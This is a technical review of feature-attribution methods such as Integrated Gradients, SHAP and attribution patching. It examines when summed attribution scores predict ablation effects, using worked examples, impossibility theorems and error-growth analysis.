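# Reliability of Feature-Attribution Methods That Sum Many Small Contributions in Neural Networks

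## Attribution scores, ablation and the sums made from them

Feature attribution methods explain a neural network's output by dividing it into shares. Each method assigns a number, the attribution score, to every pixel or word of the input or to every internal part of the network, and users read a large score as a large contribution. Several of the standard methods appeared in 2017, when researchers usually applied them to image classifiers. Researchers now apply much the same arithmetic to language models. For example, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI used it in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* to study answers that go against what a model's developers intended.

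Individual scores are often tiny, so people add them up. They add the scores of forty internal features and conclude that these features produce most of an answer, or they add one feature's scores over a thousand prompts and conclude that the feature matters in general. Switching the forty features off and running the network again tests the first conclusion. A sum can therefore be judged by which intervention's effect on the network it predicts, if any.

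### The parts that receive scores

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions, with simple nonlinear functions in between. An activation is an intermediate value that the network computes for a particular input. The gradient of the output with respect to an activation is the rate at which the output would change if that activation changed by a tiny amount and all later values were recomputed. A single backward pass, which works from the output back to the input, gives the gradients for all activations at once. It takes about twice as much computation as running the network forwards, so gradient-based scores are quick to compute.

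Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model outputs a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next. Many experiments track the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of another, so anything that raises both logits equally doesn't change the difference.

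Most language models are transformers, and the one that appears most often in this literature is GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. An attention head gives every earlier token a weight and copies information from the heavily weighted positions to the current one. As Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) describe in *Interpretability in the Wild*, each token position has a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Attention heads and blocks of ordinary neurons read from the stream and add their results back into it, and a final matrix converts it to logits. Part of a transformer is therefore a sum, but the scores of its components (heads, neurons, layers) need not add up, because everything a head writes early on later passes through attention weights, neurons and normalisation steps, which are all nonlinear.

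Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. They treat each direction as one unit of meaning, called a learned feature. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) counts a feature as important if setting it to zero causes a large change in the measure of the behaviour. Heads and neurons are part of the model's architecture, but the dictionary is made by researchers, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a graph of learned features as a hypothesis about the computation that experiments have to test.

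### The indirect-object task

In the indirect-object task, a language model reads an unfinished sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and predicts the next word. The right answer is "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause.

Wang and colleagues introduced the task and traced GPT-2 small's performance on it to 26 attention heads, which form a circuit, or a subnetwork responsible for one behaviour. Across 100,000 such sentences, the right name's logit exceeded the wrong name's by 3.56 on average and was the higher of the two in 99.3% of cases. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reported 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the same task. This figure is presumably lower because the paper counts an answer as correct only if the right name's logit is higher than every other token's, not just the wrong name's.

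Among the 26 heads, name mover heads copy the right name to the output. Negative name mover heads lower the right name's logit. Backup name mover heads do little in a normal run but take over the copying when the regular name movers are ablated.

### Four ways to compute a score

Here f is the output, x₁, x₂ and so on are the parts of the input, and x′ is the baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of content, such as a black image or a list of zeros.

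The simplest score is gradient times input:

score of part i = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use the example of an investor to explain multiplying the gradient by the input. Her capital in ten years will be 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, and she puts $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so her next dollar should go into the second. But the first investment contributes more to her final capital, $105,000 compared with $10,000. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that the formula implicitly uses a baseline of zero.

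For a linear function like the investor's this works perfectly. For a curved one, the slope at x may have little to do with how the function got there from the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is 0, even though the whole output came from x. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance:

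score of part i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the flat-topped example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives 1. In practice, 20 to 300 evaluations of the network approximate the integral.

Integrated Gradients has what Sundararajan and colleagues call the completeness property:

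sum of all scores = f(x) − f(x′)

The fundamental theorem of calculus guarantees completeness. This property is useful, but it restricts only the sum of the attributions. A rule that assigns the entire difference to x₁ and zero to every other feature also satisfies it.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let v(S) be the network's output when only the parts in the set S are present, and let d be the number of parts. Then

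score of part i = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The second bracket is what part i adds when it joins S. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) interprets the first bracket as the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i when the parts arrive in random order. The Shapley value is therefore a part's average contribution over all orders of arrival. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought it into wide use in machine learning under the name SHAP, with several methods of estimating it. The paper's "local accuracy" property is completeness with the expected output over the data as the baseline. Exact calculation needs 2ᵈ evaluations of v, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 parts, so nearly everyone estimates the values from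 samples.

The definition of v also depends on how the analyst makes a part "absent". The analyst can replace the part with a reference value, or average over realistic inputs that agree with the parts still present. The two methods give the same scores only when the parts are statistically independent, and words in a sentence or pixels in a photograph are strongly dependent.

Attribution patching carries the gradient idea inside the network. It needs a pair of prompts, a clean one on which the behaviour occurs and a corrupted one that differs in some key respect. For a component with activation a, and a measure M of the behaviour such as the logit difference, the score is

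score of component = (a on corrupted prompt − a on clean prompt) · ∂M/∂a

with the gradient evaluated on the clean prompt. This is the formula of Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, who introduced the technique under that name, runs it in the opposite direction, with the gradient evaluated on the corrupted prompt. The two versions can give different answers, since the slope is different at the two ends. Either way, two forward passes and one backward pass yield scores for every component at once. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on one prompt of 1,024 tokens, and to intervene on each of them directly would take 2.7 billion runs.

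Attribution patching has no completeness property, and it depends on a sensible choice of M. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) note in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that M cannot be a measure of distance from the network's normal output, because that distance is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its gradient is zero and every score is zero.

### Ablation and its replacement values

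Ablation means replacing a component's activation during a run and measuring how much the output changes:

effect = M(run with the replacement) − M(normal run)

Joint ablation replaces the activations of several components in the same run. People usually judge attribution scores against it because it measures the effect of changing the network. However, the result depends on the replacement values, which are necessary because the next layer still needs an input.

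Zero is the easiest replacement value for an ablated activation. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, and suggest that later components may rely on the average activation as a kind of constant. Setting activations to zero can also put the network into a state it never reaches on real text. Zero is easier to justify for learned features, because a feature's activation is zero whenever what it responds to is absent. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) uses zero for single prompts that have no contrasting prompt.

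Mean ablation replaces the component's activation with its average over some set of prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that this deletes the information that varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. The choice of set therefore matters a good deal. In the indirect-object task, every sentence repeats a name, so an average over those sentences would still encode that some name appears twice. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each sentence template to keep the grammar intact.

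The remaining option is to replace the activation with one from a single contrasting prompt, which makes the ablation a case of activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the steps for the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one activation with the saved one, and measures how far the logits move from Rome towards Paris. This is repeated for every component of interest. Using an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt as the contrast would instead find the components that track the language of the text, and might miss those that deal with the landmark. In the indirect-object task, changing the second "John" to "Mary" reverses the right answer but changes little else, so the experiment cannot reveal which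 components recognise names.

Some researchers draw contrasting activations from many prompts and average the results. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that this resampling averages the effects of many different activations, whereas mean ablation inserts the average activation, and that the two give different results in a nonlinear network. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), studies often leave such choices implicit.

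An attribution score with a zero baseline and an ablation with a mean replacement measure different things, so they can disagree without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey show how much the baseline alone can change the result. For f = x₁·x₂ at the point (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives each input 0.5 if the baseline is (0, 0), but gives the first input 0 and the second 1 if the baseline is (1, 0).

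### Two worked examples

Attribution scores and ablation results can differ even when their baselines match, as the functions of two inputs in the table show. Both inputs are 1, the baseline is 0, and ablating an input means replacing it with 0. The last two rows show how much the output falls.

| | min(1, x₁ + x₂) | x₁·x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Output at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
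| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Ablating one input alone | 0 | 1 |
| Ablating both together | 1 | 1 |

For the function min(1, x₁ + x₂) at the input (1, 1), both gradients are 0 because the inputs sum to 2 and the function is flat above its cap of 1. Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output rises until each input reaches 0.5 and then stays at 1, so the gradient for each input averages 0.5. The Shapley calculation also gives each input 0.5, because it averages over the two orders in which the inputs can be added, and whichever comes first adds 1 while the other adds nothing. Ablating either input alone leaves the output at 1 because the other input is enough to keep it there. Shrikumar and colleagues use a small network with this behaviour to show that gradients and one-at-a-time removal both miss inputs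 whose effect has saturated.

For x₁·x₂, the gradient with respect to each input equals the other input, which is 1. Along the straight line, the gradient rises evenly from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5. In the Shapley calculation, the input added last now contributes the whole output. Ablating either input reduces the output to 0, and ablating the other as well changes nothing further.

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both assign 0.5 to each input, for the saturating function and for the product alike. Yet removing one input leaves the saturating function's output unchanged and reduces the product to 0. The two scores do sum to 1, which is the effect of ablating both inputs. Gradient times input matches the effect of each single-input ablation exactly, but its scores sum to 0 for the saturating function and 2 for the product, when the true joint effect is 1 in both cases.

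Gradient times input succeeds with single ablations here only because of the functions chosen, and it already fails for the flat-topped function of one variable above. The problem with the sums is more general. The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, which is +1 for the saturating function and −1 for the product. Zhang and Wang (2026) observe in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that patching components jointly adds cross terms, which depend on how the slope for one component changes as another moves. For the product, the two gradient-based estimates predict a fall of 2, and the cross term reduces this to the true fall of 1.

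Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller input at every point on the line from the baseline, while the Shapley value gives each input 0.5. They consider the preference between the two somewhat subjective. The Integrated Gradients score of 0 for x₂ is a bad prediction of ablation, because setting x₂ to 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0.

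Similar structures occur in real networks, and Heimersheim and Nanda describe them as logic gates. The saturating function resembles an OR gate, in which either part suffices, and the product resembles an AND gate, which needs both. They also show that the results depend on the direction of the experiment. Corrupting one part at a time in a working run exposes both inputs of an AND gate but neither input of an OR gate. Restoring one part at a time in a corrupted run does the reverse. The backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small are an example of the OR case. When other heads compensate for an ablated one, which researchers call self-repair, the ablation understates how much that head contributed.

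### What people add up, and what each sum could predict

The most common sum adds the scores of all the input parts for one output. If the method has the completeness property, this sum predicts exactly how much the output changes when the whole input is replaced with the baseline. This is true even if the method divides the total badly among the parts.

More often people want the sum over a group, such as the pixels of one object or the forty features from the beginning. The matching intervention is to ablate that group jointly and leave everything else in place. Ancona and colleagues call this test Sensitivity-n. A method passes if, for every set of n inputs, the scores add up to the change in output when those n are removed. Removing inputs one at a time passes for n = 1 by construction, and Integrated Gradients passes when n is the total number of inputs. None of the methods they compared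 passes for every n unless the network behaves linearly. They also rewrite the effect of removing one input as an average of gradients, as in Integrated Gradients, except that only that input moves while the others stay fixed. The two methods therefore differ in the path from baseline to input, and the path determines which removal the scores can predict.

Scores for internal components can also count the same contribution twice, because one component can feed another. Suppose a head in layer 7 passes a signal to a head in layer 8, which passes it on to the output, and the output is 1. Ablating either head reduces the output to 0, so each head scores 1 and the scores add up to 2. Nanda notes that the attribution-patching scores of heads in the same layer add up to the layer's score, but that this fails for heads in different layers. Even within a layer, the scores add up only to a linear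 approximation of the effect of replacing the whole layer.

A single feature's scores can be summed over prompts or over token positions, and the two sums behave differently. Each prompt is a separate run, so an ablation in one cannot affect another. The average of the true effects is therefore the true average effect, and any error in an average of scores comes from the individual scores. Token positions within one prompt share a run. A learned feature belongs to one layer, and attention carries information between positions only into later layers, so the feature on the fifth token cannot change the same feature on the ninth. But later layers can combine the two, and their joint effect may then differ from the sum of their separate effects, as it does in the two worked examples. The right comparison for a sum over positions is an ablation of the feature at all positions at once.

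The sum over paths is the least visible because every gradient already contains one. Ancona and colleagues write the gradient as a sum over all routes from a unit to the output, where each route contributes the product of the weights and slopes along it. The total predicts the effect of a tiny change to the unit. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to find their circuit, makes a finite change to one route by replacing a head's output only where a chosen later component receives it. Adding up routes is unreliable when their effects oppose each other. Suppose a component raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.1. If the estimate for the indirect route is 10% too large, the total comes to 0.01, a tenth of the right value. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching missed some important components because of this kind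 of cancellation.

Any of these sums can use signed scores or their absolute values. A sum meant to predict a change in output should keep the signs, so that positive and negative contributions offset each other. This offsetting also hides individual effects. A head that raises the logit difference by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half has a signed average of 0 and an average absolute score of 1. In the indirect-object task, a signed total over name movers and negative name movers would make the group look weaker than its individual heads are.

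Syed and colleagues rank connections by absolute scores averaged over prompt pairs. Kramár and colleagues also take the absolute value before averaging, so that effects of opposite sign on different prompts do not cancel. However, a sum of absolute scores no longer equals the drop in output from any single ablation, unless all the effects have the same sign. Absolute scores are useful for drawing up a shortlist, and Kramár and colleagues use them this way, running the real intervention on each component in turn from the largest score down.

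## What has been proved about additive attribution scores

In both worked examples, some scores failed to predict the effect of ablation. Several theorems limit how much any formula for dividing up the output can improve on this. The theorems are about inputs, such as pixels or the columns of a table, but the arithmetic of removal is the same for components inside a network.

### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

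Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider someone who wants to know how a model's output responds to small changes in one input. A loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would help, and a hospital may ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. This person must use only the attribution scores to choose between two hypotheses, such as that the output rises with income near its current value or that it falls.

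The theorem covers every complete and linear method, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, whether the baseline is a single input or a distribution of inputs. Linearity here only requires that, when the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, each feature gets the same score as it would from its own function alone.

Any rule for choosing between the hypotheses has a specificity, which is its chance of correctly keeping the first one, and a sensitivity, which is its chance of correctly switching to the second. Bilodeau and colleagues take both at their worst over all the models that fit the hypothesis, and prove that for any rule based on the scores

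specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin without looking at the scores gives 0.5 + 0.5, so no such rule has a better guarantee than guessing.

Two functions of a single input show why. The input is x = 1 and the baseline is 0:

A(x) = x

B(x) = 3x − max(0, 4x − 2)

Let A(x) = x, and let B rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then fall to 1 at x = 1. With a baseline of x = 0 and an input of x = 1, both functions go from 0 to 1, so any complete method must give x a score of 1 in both cases. But raising x from 1 to 1.1 increases A to 1.1 and decreases B to 0.9. The problem remains even with more inputs, because if we add the same function of the other inputs to A and B, linearity keeps the score of x at 1.

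The general proof works the same way. For a function of one input, the score is the output at x minus the average output over the baseline. The proof assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood of x, which is nearly always true of a black image or a training set. The behaviour near x then fixes the first term but not the second, so we can change the function's slope outside that neighbourhood until the score takes any value we choose. We can do the same for a function with the opposite behaviour near x. The proof also assumes that the class of models contains functions that behave as required near x and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks built from ReLU units, which compute max(0, z), meet this condition, and B needs only one such unit.

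The gradient at x = 1 is 1 for A and −1 for B, so it distinguishes the two. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes to an input, the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to that input. They also prove that complete and linear methods lack this guarantee even for such small changes.

The theorem establishes less about ablation than its title suggests. It rules out using the scores to predict the effects of small input changes, but leaves open whether sums of scores predict the effect of removing inputs. Setting x to 0 lowers the outputs of A and B by exactly 1, which matches the score. More generally, the models constructed in the proof are all sums of one-input functions. With a single baseline point, replacing any set of their inputs with baseline values changes the output by exactly the sum of those inputs' scores.

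### Querying the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model many times to test it directly. For the watermark, this means randomly changing its pixels within a chosen range and checking whether the output changes. They assume that the model is Lipschitz, meaning its output cannot change faster than some fixed rate. Any sizeable change in output must therefore extend over a region of inputs, which enough random queries will hit. The test never gives a false positive, and its chance of missing a real dependence shrinks geometrically with the number of queries.

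In one example, the watermark covers 10 pixels, and the question is whether a 5% change in the pixel values can change the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect a real dependence more than 90% of the time. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs varied together. The proof about complete and linear methods also works with Lipschitz functions, so knowing that the model is Lipschitz does not make those methods reliable.

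Questions about ablation often take much less compute to answer. Measuring the effect of switching off forty particular features together takes one extra run per prompt. Attribution scores save work mainly when there are too many candidate groups to test.

### Deletion and insertion errors

You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, study removal directly. They frame their results for networks that compute their output as a sum of contributions, but the proofs apply to any list of scores α₁, …, α_d for d inputs. With a baseline of zero, each set S of inputs has two errors:

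deletion error = | f(x) − f(x with S set to 0) − Σ αᵢ over S |

insertion error = | f(x with everything outside S set to 0) − f(0) − Σ αᵢ over S |

They then add up the errors over all possible sets. A list of scores with a total deletion error of zero would pass the Sensitivity-n test of Ancona and colleagues for every n.

No list of scores can match the effect of every deletion for a product of several inputs that all equal 1. Deleting any one or more of the inputs lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each score would have to be 1, but so would the sum of every pair. For two inputs, the three deletion errors are the absolute values of 1 − α₁, 1 − α₂ and 1 − α₁ − α₂. Before taking absolute values, the sum of the first two expressions minus the third is 1, so the errors add up to at least 1 whatever the scores are. The scores from the earlier worked example, 0.5 each from Integrated Gradients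 and 1 each from gradient times input, both reach this minimum.

You et al. extend this argument to more inputs. They prove that finding the best list of scores is a linear program, and that any set of weights that makes the scores cancel, as they did above, gives a lower bound on the total error. They do not prove how fast the bound grows, but they conjecture that it grows exponentially, after solving the program numerically for 2 to 20 inputs and fitting an exponential curve to the results.

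For the product, a short calculation settles the matter. The inputs are interchangeable, so some best list gives all of them the same score t. Writing C(d, k) for the number of ways to choose k inputs out of d, the total deletion error is

Σ over k from 1 to d of C(d, k) · |1 − kt|

When d is even, this total error is smallest at t = 2/d, where it equals C(d, d/2) − 1. This minimum grows exponentially, from 1 for two inputs to 184,755 for twenty. But the number of possible deletions grows faster, so the average error per deletion falls from 0.33 to 0.18.

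This average makes the best list look more accurate than it is, because the list is tuned to subsets of about ten inputs, and most subsets of twenty inputs are about that size. The list gives each input a score of 0.1, which is exactly right for deleting ten inputs. But it predicts a fall of 0.1 for deleting one input and 2 for deleting all twenty, when the true fall is 1 in both cases. Scores of 1 would be right for single deletions but would predict a fall of 10 for deleting ten inputs.

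For the same product, giving every input a score of zero produces a total insertion error of only 1, because the scores are wrong only on the full set. You et al. therefore turn to a sum of two overlapping products, one over the first two thirds of the inputs and the other over the last two thirds. They prove a lower bound on the insertion error for this sum, and again conjecture that it grows exponentially. At twenty inputs, their fitted curve reaches a total of only about 200 across more than a million sets, and both products are zero on most of those sets.

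In their paper, You and colleagues call their result bleaker than that of Bilodeau and colleagues, which they say concerns functions with many linear pieces. However, B has only two pieces. The more important difference is that one theorem is about small changes to features and the other is about removing them.

### Scores for groups of inputs

A product of inputs is easy to explain if a score can belong to a group of inputs. We give the set of all the inputs a score of 1, which counts as lost when any input is deleted and as gained only when all are present. Every deletion and insertion error is then zero. The two overlapping products need two groups. You et al. prove that for any polynomial with m terms, m groups are enough to make every error zero.

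The saturating function min(1, x₁ + x₂) shows how this works when the groups overlap. For inputs that are either 0 or 1, it equals x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. When both inputs are 1, x₁ and x₂ each get a score of 1 and the pair gets −1. Deleting x₁ removes its own score and the pair's score, which sum to 0, so the predicted output correctly stays at 1. Deleting both inputs removes all three scores, which sum to 1, so the predicted output correctly falls to 0.

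This shifts the difficulty to finding the groups. A function of d on-or-off inputs can have as many as 2ᵈ − 1 terms, so the theorem is useful only if the actual number of terms is much smaller. A model trained by You and colleagues proposes groups, each containing 20% of an image's patches or a text's tokens. An existing network makes a prediction from each group separately, and the final output is a weighted sum of these predictions, with many weights equal to zero. They report better performance than other additive networks on image and text tasks.

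The scores in such a model add up correctly because the model computes its output by adding them. But it is a new model, and its scores don't explain what the original network does with the complete input. The groups it learns may also not match the terms of the function, and the zero-error guarantee holds only when they do.

### Unstated choices

Sarpong and Commey judge attribution methods less harshly. They argue that many well-known failures come from using a method to answer a question it was not designed for. Their taxonomy lists five choices that can define a method: what it means for an input to be absent, the baseline, the path from the baseline, the distribution of perturbations, and the rule for passing credit back through the layers. If two methods differ in these choices, researchers may learn nothing about the model from a disagreement between the methods. Sarpong and Commey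 consider dependence on the baseline a fault only when researchers don't state the baseline or when they present their scores as the only correct ones.

Their remedy is a ten-item reporting checklist, which includes the model, the exact output being explained (such as a logit or a probability), the units being scored, the baseline, the removal rule, the number of samples and the known failure modes. They suggest investigating a disagreement between two methods by first checking that both explain the same output in the same units, then comparing their removal rules and baselines, and then measuring the sampling error of each. They count a disagreement as real only if it remains after these checks.

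The functions A and B fit this account well. A score of 1 correctly describes what happens when x goes to 0, and the mistake is to use it to predict what happens at 1.1. The product of many inputs doesn't fit, because no list of individual scores passes every deletion test even though the baseline, removal rule and target are all stated. Better reporting would clarify what a score measures, but when inputs interact, adding their individual scores still wouldn't give the correct effect for every deletion.

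### Do the worst cases matter for trained networks?

Bilodeau and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the worst-case theorem has some practical importance, even though nobody trains a network to defeat attribution methods. The first is a family of simple curves, a·xⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. They argue that at x = 1 the score and the slope have opposite signs for at least a quarter of these curves, for baselines where the average of xⁿ is between 0.5 and 1. Their proof drops a term that is zero only if the baseline's mean is zero, and the claim is false without this condition. For example, with n = 2 and a baseline of 0.8, the signs disagree for only about 2% of the curves.

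Their experiments are more convincing. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. On 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction. They recorded whether raising the input raised the output, and whether the output moved more than usual. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance at predicting either result in almost every case. Gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but all the methods were close to chance on single pixels. So the methods can fail on ordinary trained networks as well as on specially built functions. But these networks were small, and the experiments again tested small changes, not replacement with the baseline.

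Whether attribution scores are informative depends on what else is known about the function the model computes. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down the functions the model could be computing. By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. The paper also derives conditions under which such methods become informative.

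*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) studies scores computed by removing inputs, including Shapley values. It proves a limit on how much the scores can change when the input or the model changes slightly, provided the model is Lipschitz and its outputs are bounded. This stability guarantee is useful, but smoothness alone isn't enough to distinguish A from B, which are both Lipschitz and have the same score.

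Lin and colleagues also show how the removal rule affects what the scores describe. If the replacement values ignore the remaining inputs, two models that agree on all realistic inputs may still get different scores. Replacement values that fit the remaining inputs prevent this but may make the scores less stable, because a small change in one input can greatly change which values fit.

Retraining can also make attribution rankings unstable. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can reflect the model, stay the same across retraining and put every pair in order. Equally good models can rely on different members of a correlated pair, so a ranking that reflects the model must flip when retraining changes which member the model relies on. They checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean, and found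 unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models brought the rate of flips below 1%, but required declaring ties.

Caraker and colleagues use "complete" to mean that a ranking orders every pair, a property unrelated to sums. They also cite Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although Integrated Gradients has both. The averaged scores that Caraker and colleagues use describe what a training procedure tends to produce, so predicting the effect of an ablation in one particular network requires that network's own scores.

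*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) proves that simple transformers cannot, except in trivial cases, represent a function that adds up one weight per token. The attention weights at each position must sum to one, so attending more to one token means attending less to the others. The models that Bilodeau and colleagues construct are additive, so their proof does not apply exactly to these transformers. But this gives little reason to trust summed scores, because interactions between inputs make the deletion tests fail.

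*SPEX* (2025) observes that a small number of interactions between inputs often drives a language model's output, and presents a method that searches for them without trying every combination. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reports that this method scales to about 1,000 inputs, and cites other work which found that transformers compute functions with few important terms, each involving few inputs. If this holds generally, a product of twenty inputs is unusual, and a manageable number of group scores could describe most outputs. Scores for single words would still mislead in ordinary sentences. In an example from *SPEX*, methods that score each word separately give positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails", even though the positive sentiment comes from the two words together.

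## How errors grow when many small scores are added

Even when no list of scores matches the effect of every deletion, a sum of scores could be close enough to be useful, depending on how their errors combine. An error of a thousandth of a logit hardly matters for one feature, but over ten thousand features such errors can nearly cancel or add up to as much as the effect being measured.

### The joint effect to second order

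*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) defines F(t₁, …, tₙ) as the measure of the behaviour after moving each component i by a fraction tᵢ of the distance from its normal activation to its replacement value, with all later layers recomputed. Setting every tᵢ to 0 gives the normal run, and setting every tᵢ to 1 moves all n components the full distance. The attribution-patching score of component i is the slope gᵢ = ∂F/∂tᵢ in the normal run.

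A Taylor expansion of the joint effect gives

F(1, …, 1) − F(0, …, 0) = Σ gᵢ + ½ Σ Gᵢᵢ + Σ over pairs i < j of Gᵢⱼ + remainder

Here Gᵢⱼ is the second derivative of F with respect to tᵢ and tⱼ, which is how fast the slope for component i changes as tⱼ changes. The remainder contains the third-order and higher terms. Everything to the right of Σ gᵢ is the error from adding up the scores.

Each of the n diagonal terms Gᵢᵢ also appears when component i moves alone, because the effect of that move is gᵢ + ½Gᵢᵢ plus a remainder. Researchers can therefore account for these terms by ablating or correcting components one at a time. The n(n − 1)/2 cross terms arise only when two components move together, so no single-component measurement includes them.

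Suppose f = (x₁ + … + x₁₀₀)², with all hundred inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0. Setting every input to 0 lowers the output from 10,000 to 0. Each gradient is 200, so the gradient-based scores predict a fall of 20,000. Ablating one input lowers the output from 100² to 99², a fall of 199, so the exact effects of all hundred single ablations add up to 19,900. Using these exact effects instead of the gradient-based scores removes only 1% of the error, because the other 99% comes from the 4,950 cross terms between pairs of inputs.

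Zhang and Wang compute the diagonal terms with Hessian-vector products. Each product uses an extra backward pass to multiply the matrix of second derivatives by a chosen vector, without writing out the matrix. They also prove a limit on the error of a sum in which only the least reliable scores get this correction. However, this limit covers only the distance from the sum of the separate effects, which is 19,900 for the squared sum. They estimate that measuring the cross terms would take on the order of n² products. That estimate is for listing each term. One product is enough to find their total over a fixed group, because multiplying the matrix by a vector of ones adds up each row. A joint ablation takes even less compute and includes the remainder.

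Half the sum of row i is component i's diagonal correction plus half of each of its cross terms. If we add this amount to each score, the scores sum to the joint effect to second order, but each score no longer estimates the effect of ablating its component alone.

Scoring pairs of inputs doesn't automatically solve the problem either. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) applies Integrated Gradients twice to score every pair of inputs, including each input with itself. Adding up the pair scores that involve an input recovers its ordinary score. For x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), each input paired with itself gets 0.25 and the two inputs together get 0.5. These scores correctly add up to 1. But x₁ adds nothing to the baseline when x₂ is absent, so the 0.25 for x₁ paired with itself is a bad prediction of its effect alone.

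*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) uses the same expansion to estimate how groups of training examples affect a model. The pairwise terms are large for examples that resemble each other, so a sum of individual scores, which omits those terms, is systematically wrong for groups of near-duplicates.

In language models, the cross terms vanish if the rest of the network is affine (linear plus a constant) over the activations in question, as *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) notes for learned features. They did not vanish in Qwen3-8B on the indirect-object task. For each head, Zhang and colleagues divided the square root of the sum of the squared cross terms by the size of the diagonal term. The median ratio rose from 5.8 for a set of 32 heads to 77.2 for all 1,152. Because squaring removes the signs, this ratio does not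 show how much the cross terms cancel when added.

The expansion needs a smooth function, so it fails for the saturating function min(1, x₁ + x₂), which is flat at (1, 1). But the interaction of a pair needs no derivatives, and the number of pairs is the same.

The expansion also describes shifts, which are the same as replacements only for components in the same layer. When one component feeds another, as with the heads in layers 7 and 8 earlier, a joint shift counts the same contribution twice, unlike a joint ablation. This double counting occurs even without curvature.

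### Ten thousand small effects

Suppose that 10,000 features each truly add 0.001 to the logit difference, for a total of 10. These numbers and those in the variations below are illustrative, not measured. For four kinds of error, the table shows the error in the sum of the scores as a share of the true total. It also shows the error for a group of 40 such features, whose true total is 0.04.

| Source of error | Size of the error in a sum of n scores | 40 features | 10,000 features |
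|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, standard deviation σ = 0.001 | σ√n | 16% | 1% |
| Same errors, with a correlation of ρ = 0.01 between each pair | σ√(n + n(n − 1)ρ) | 19% | 10% |
| Shared bias, b = 0.0005 | nb | 50% | 50% |
| Average pairwise interaction, c = 0.0000001 | cn(n − 1)/2 | 0.2% | 50% |

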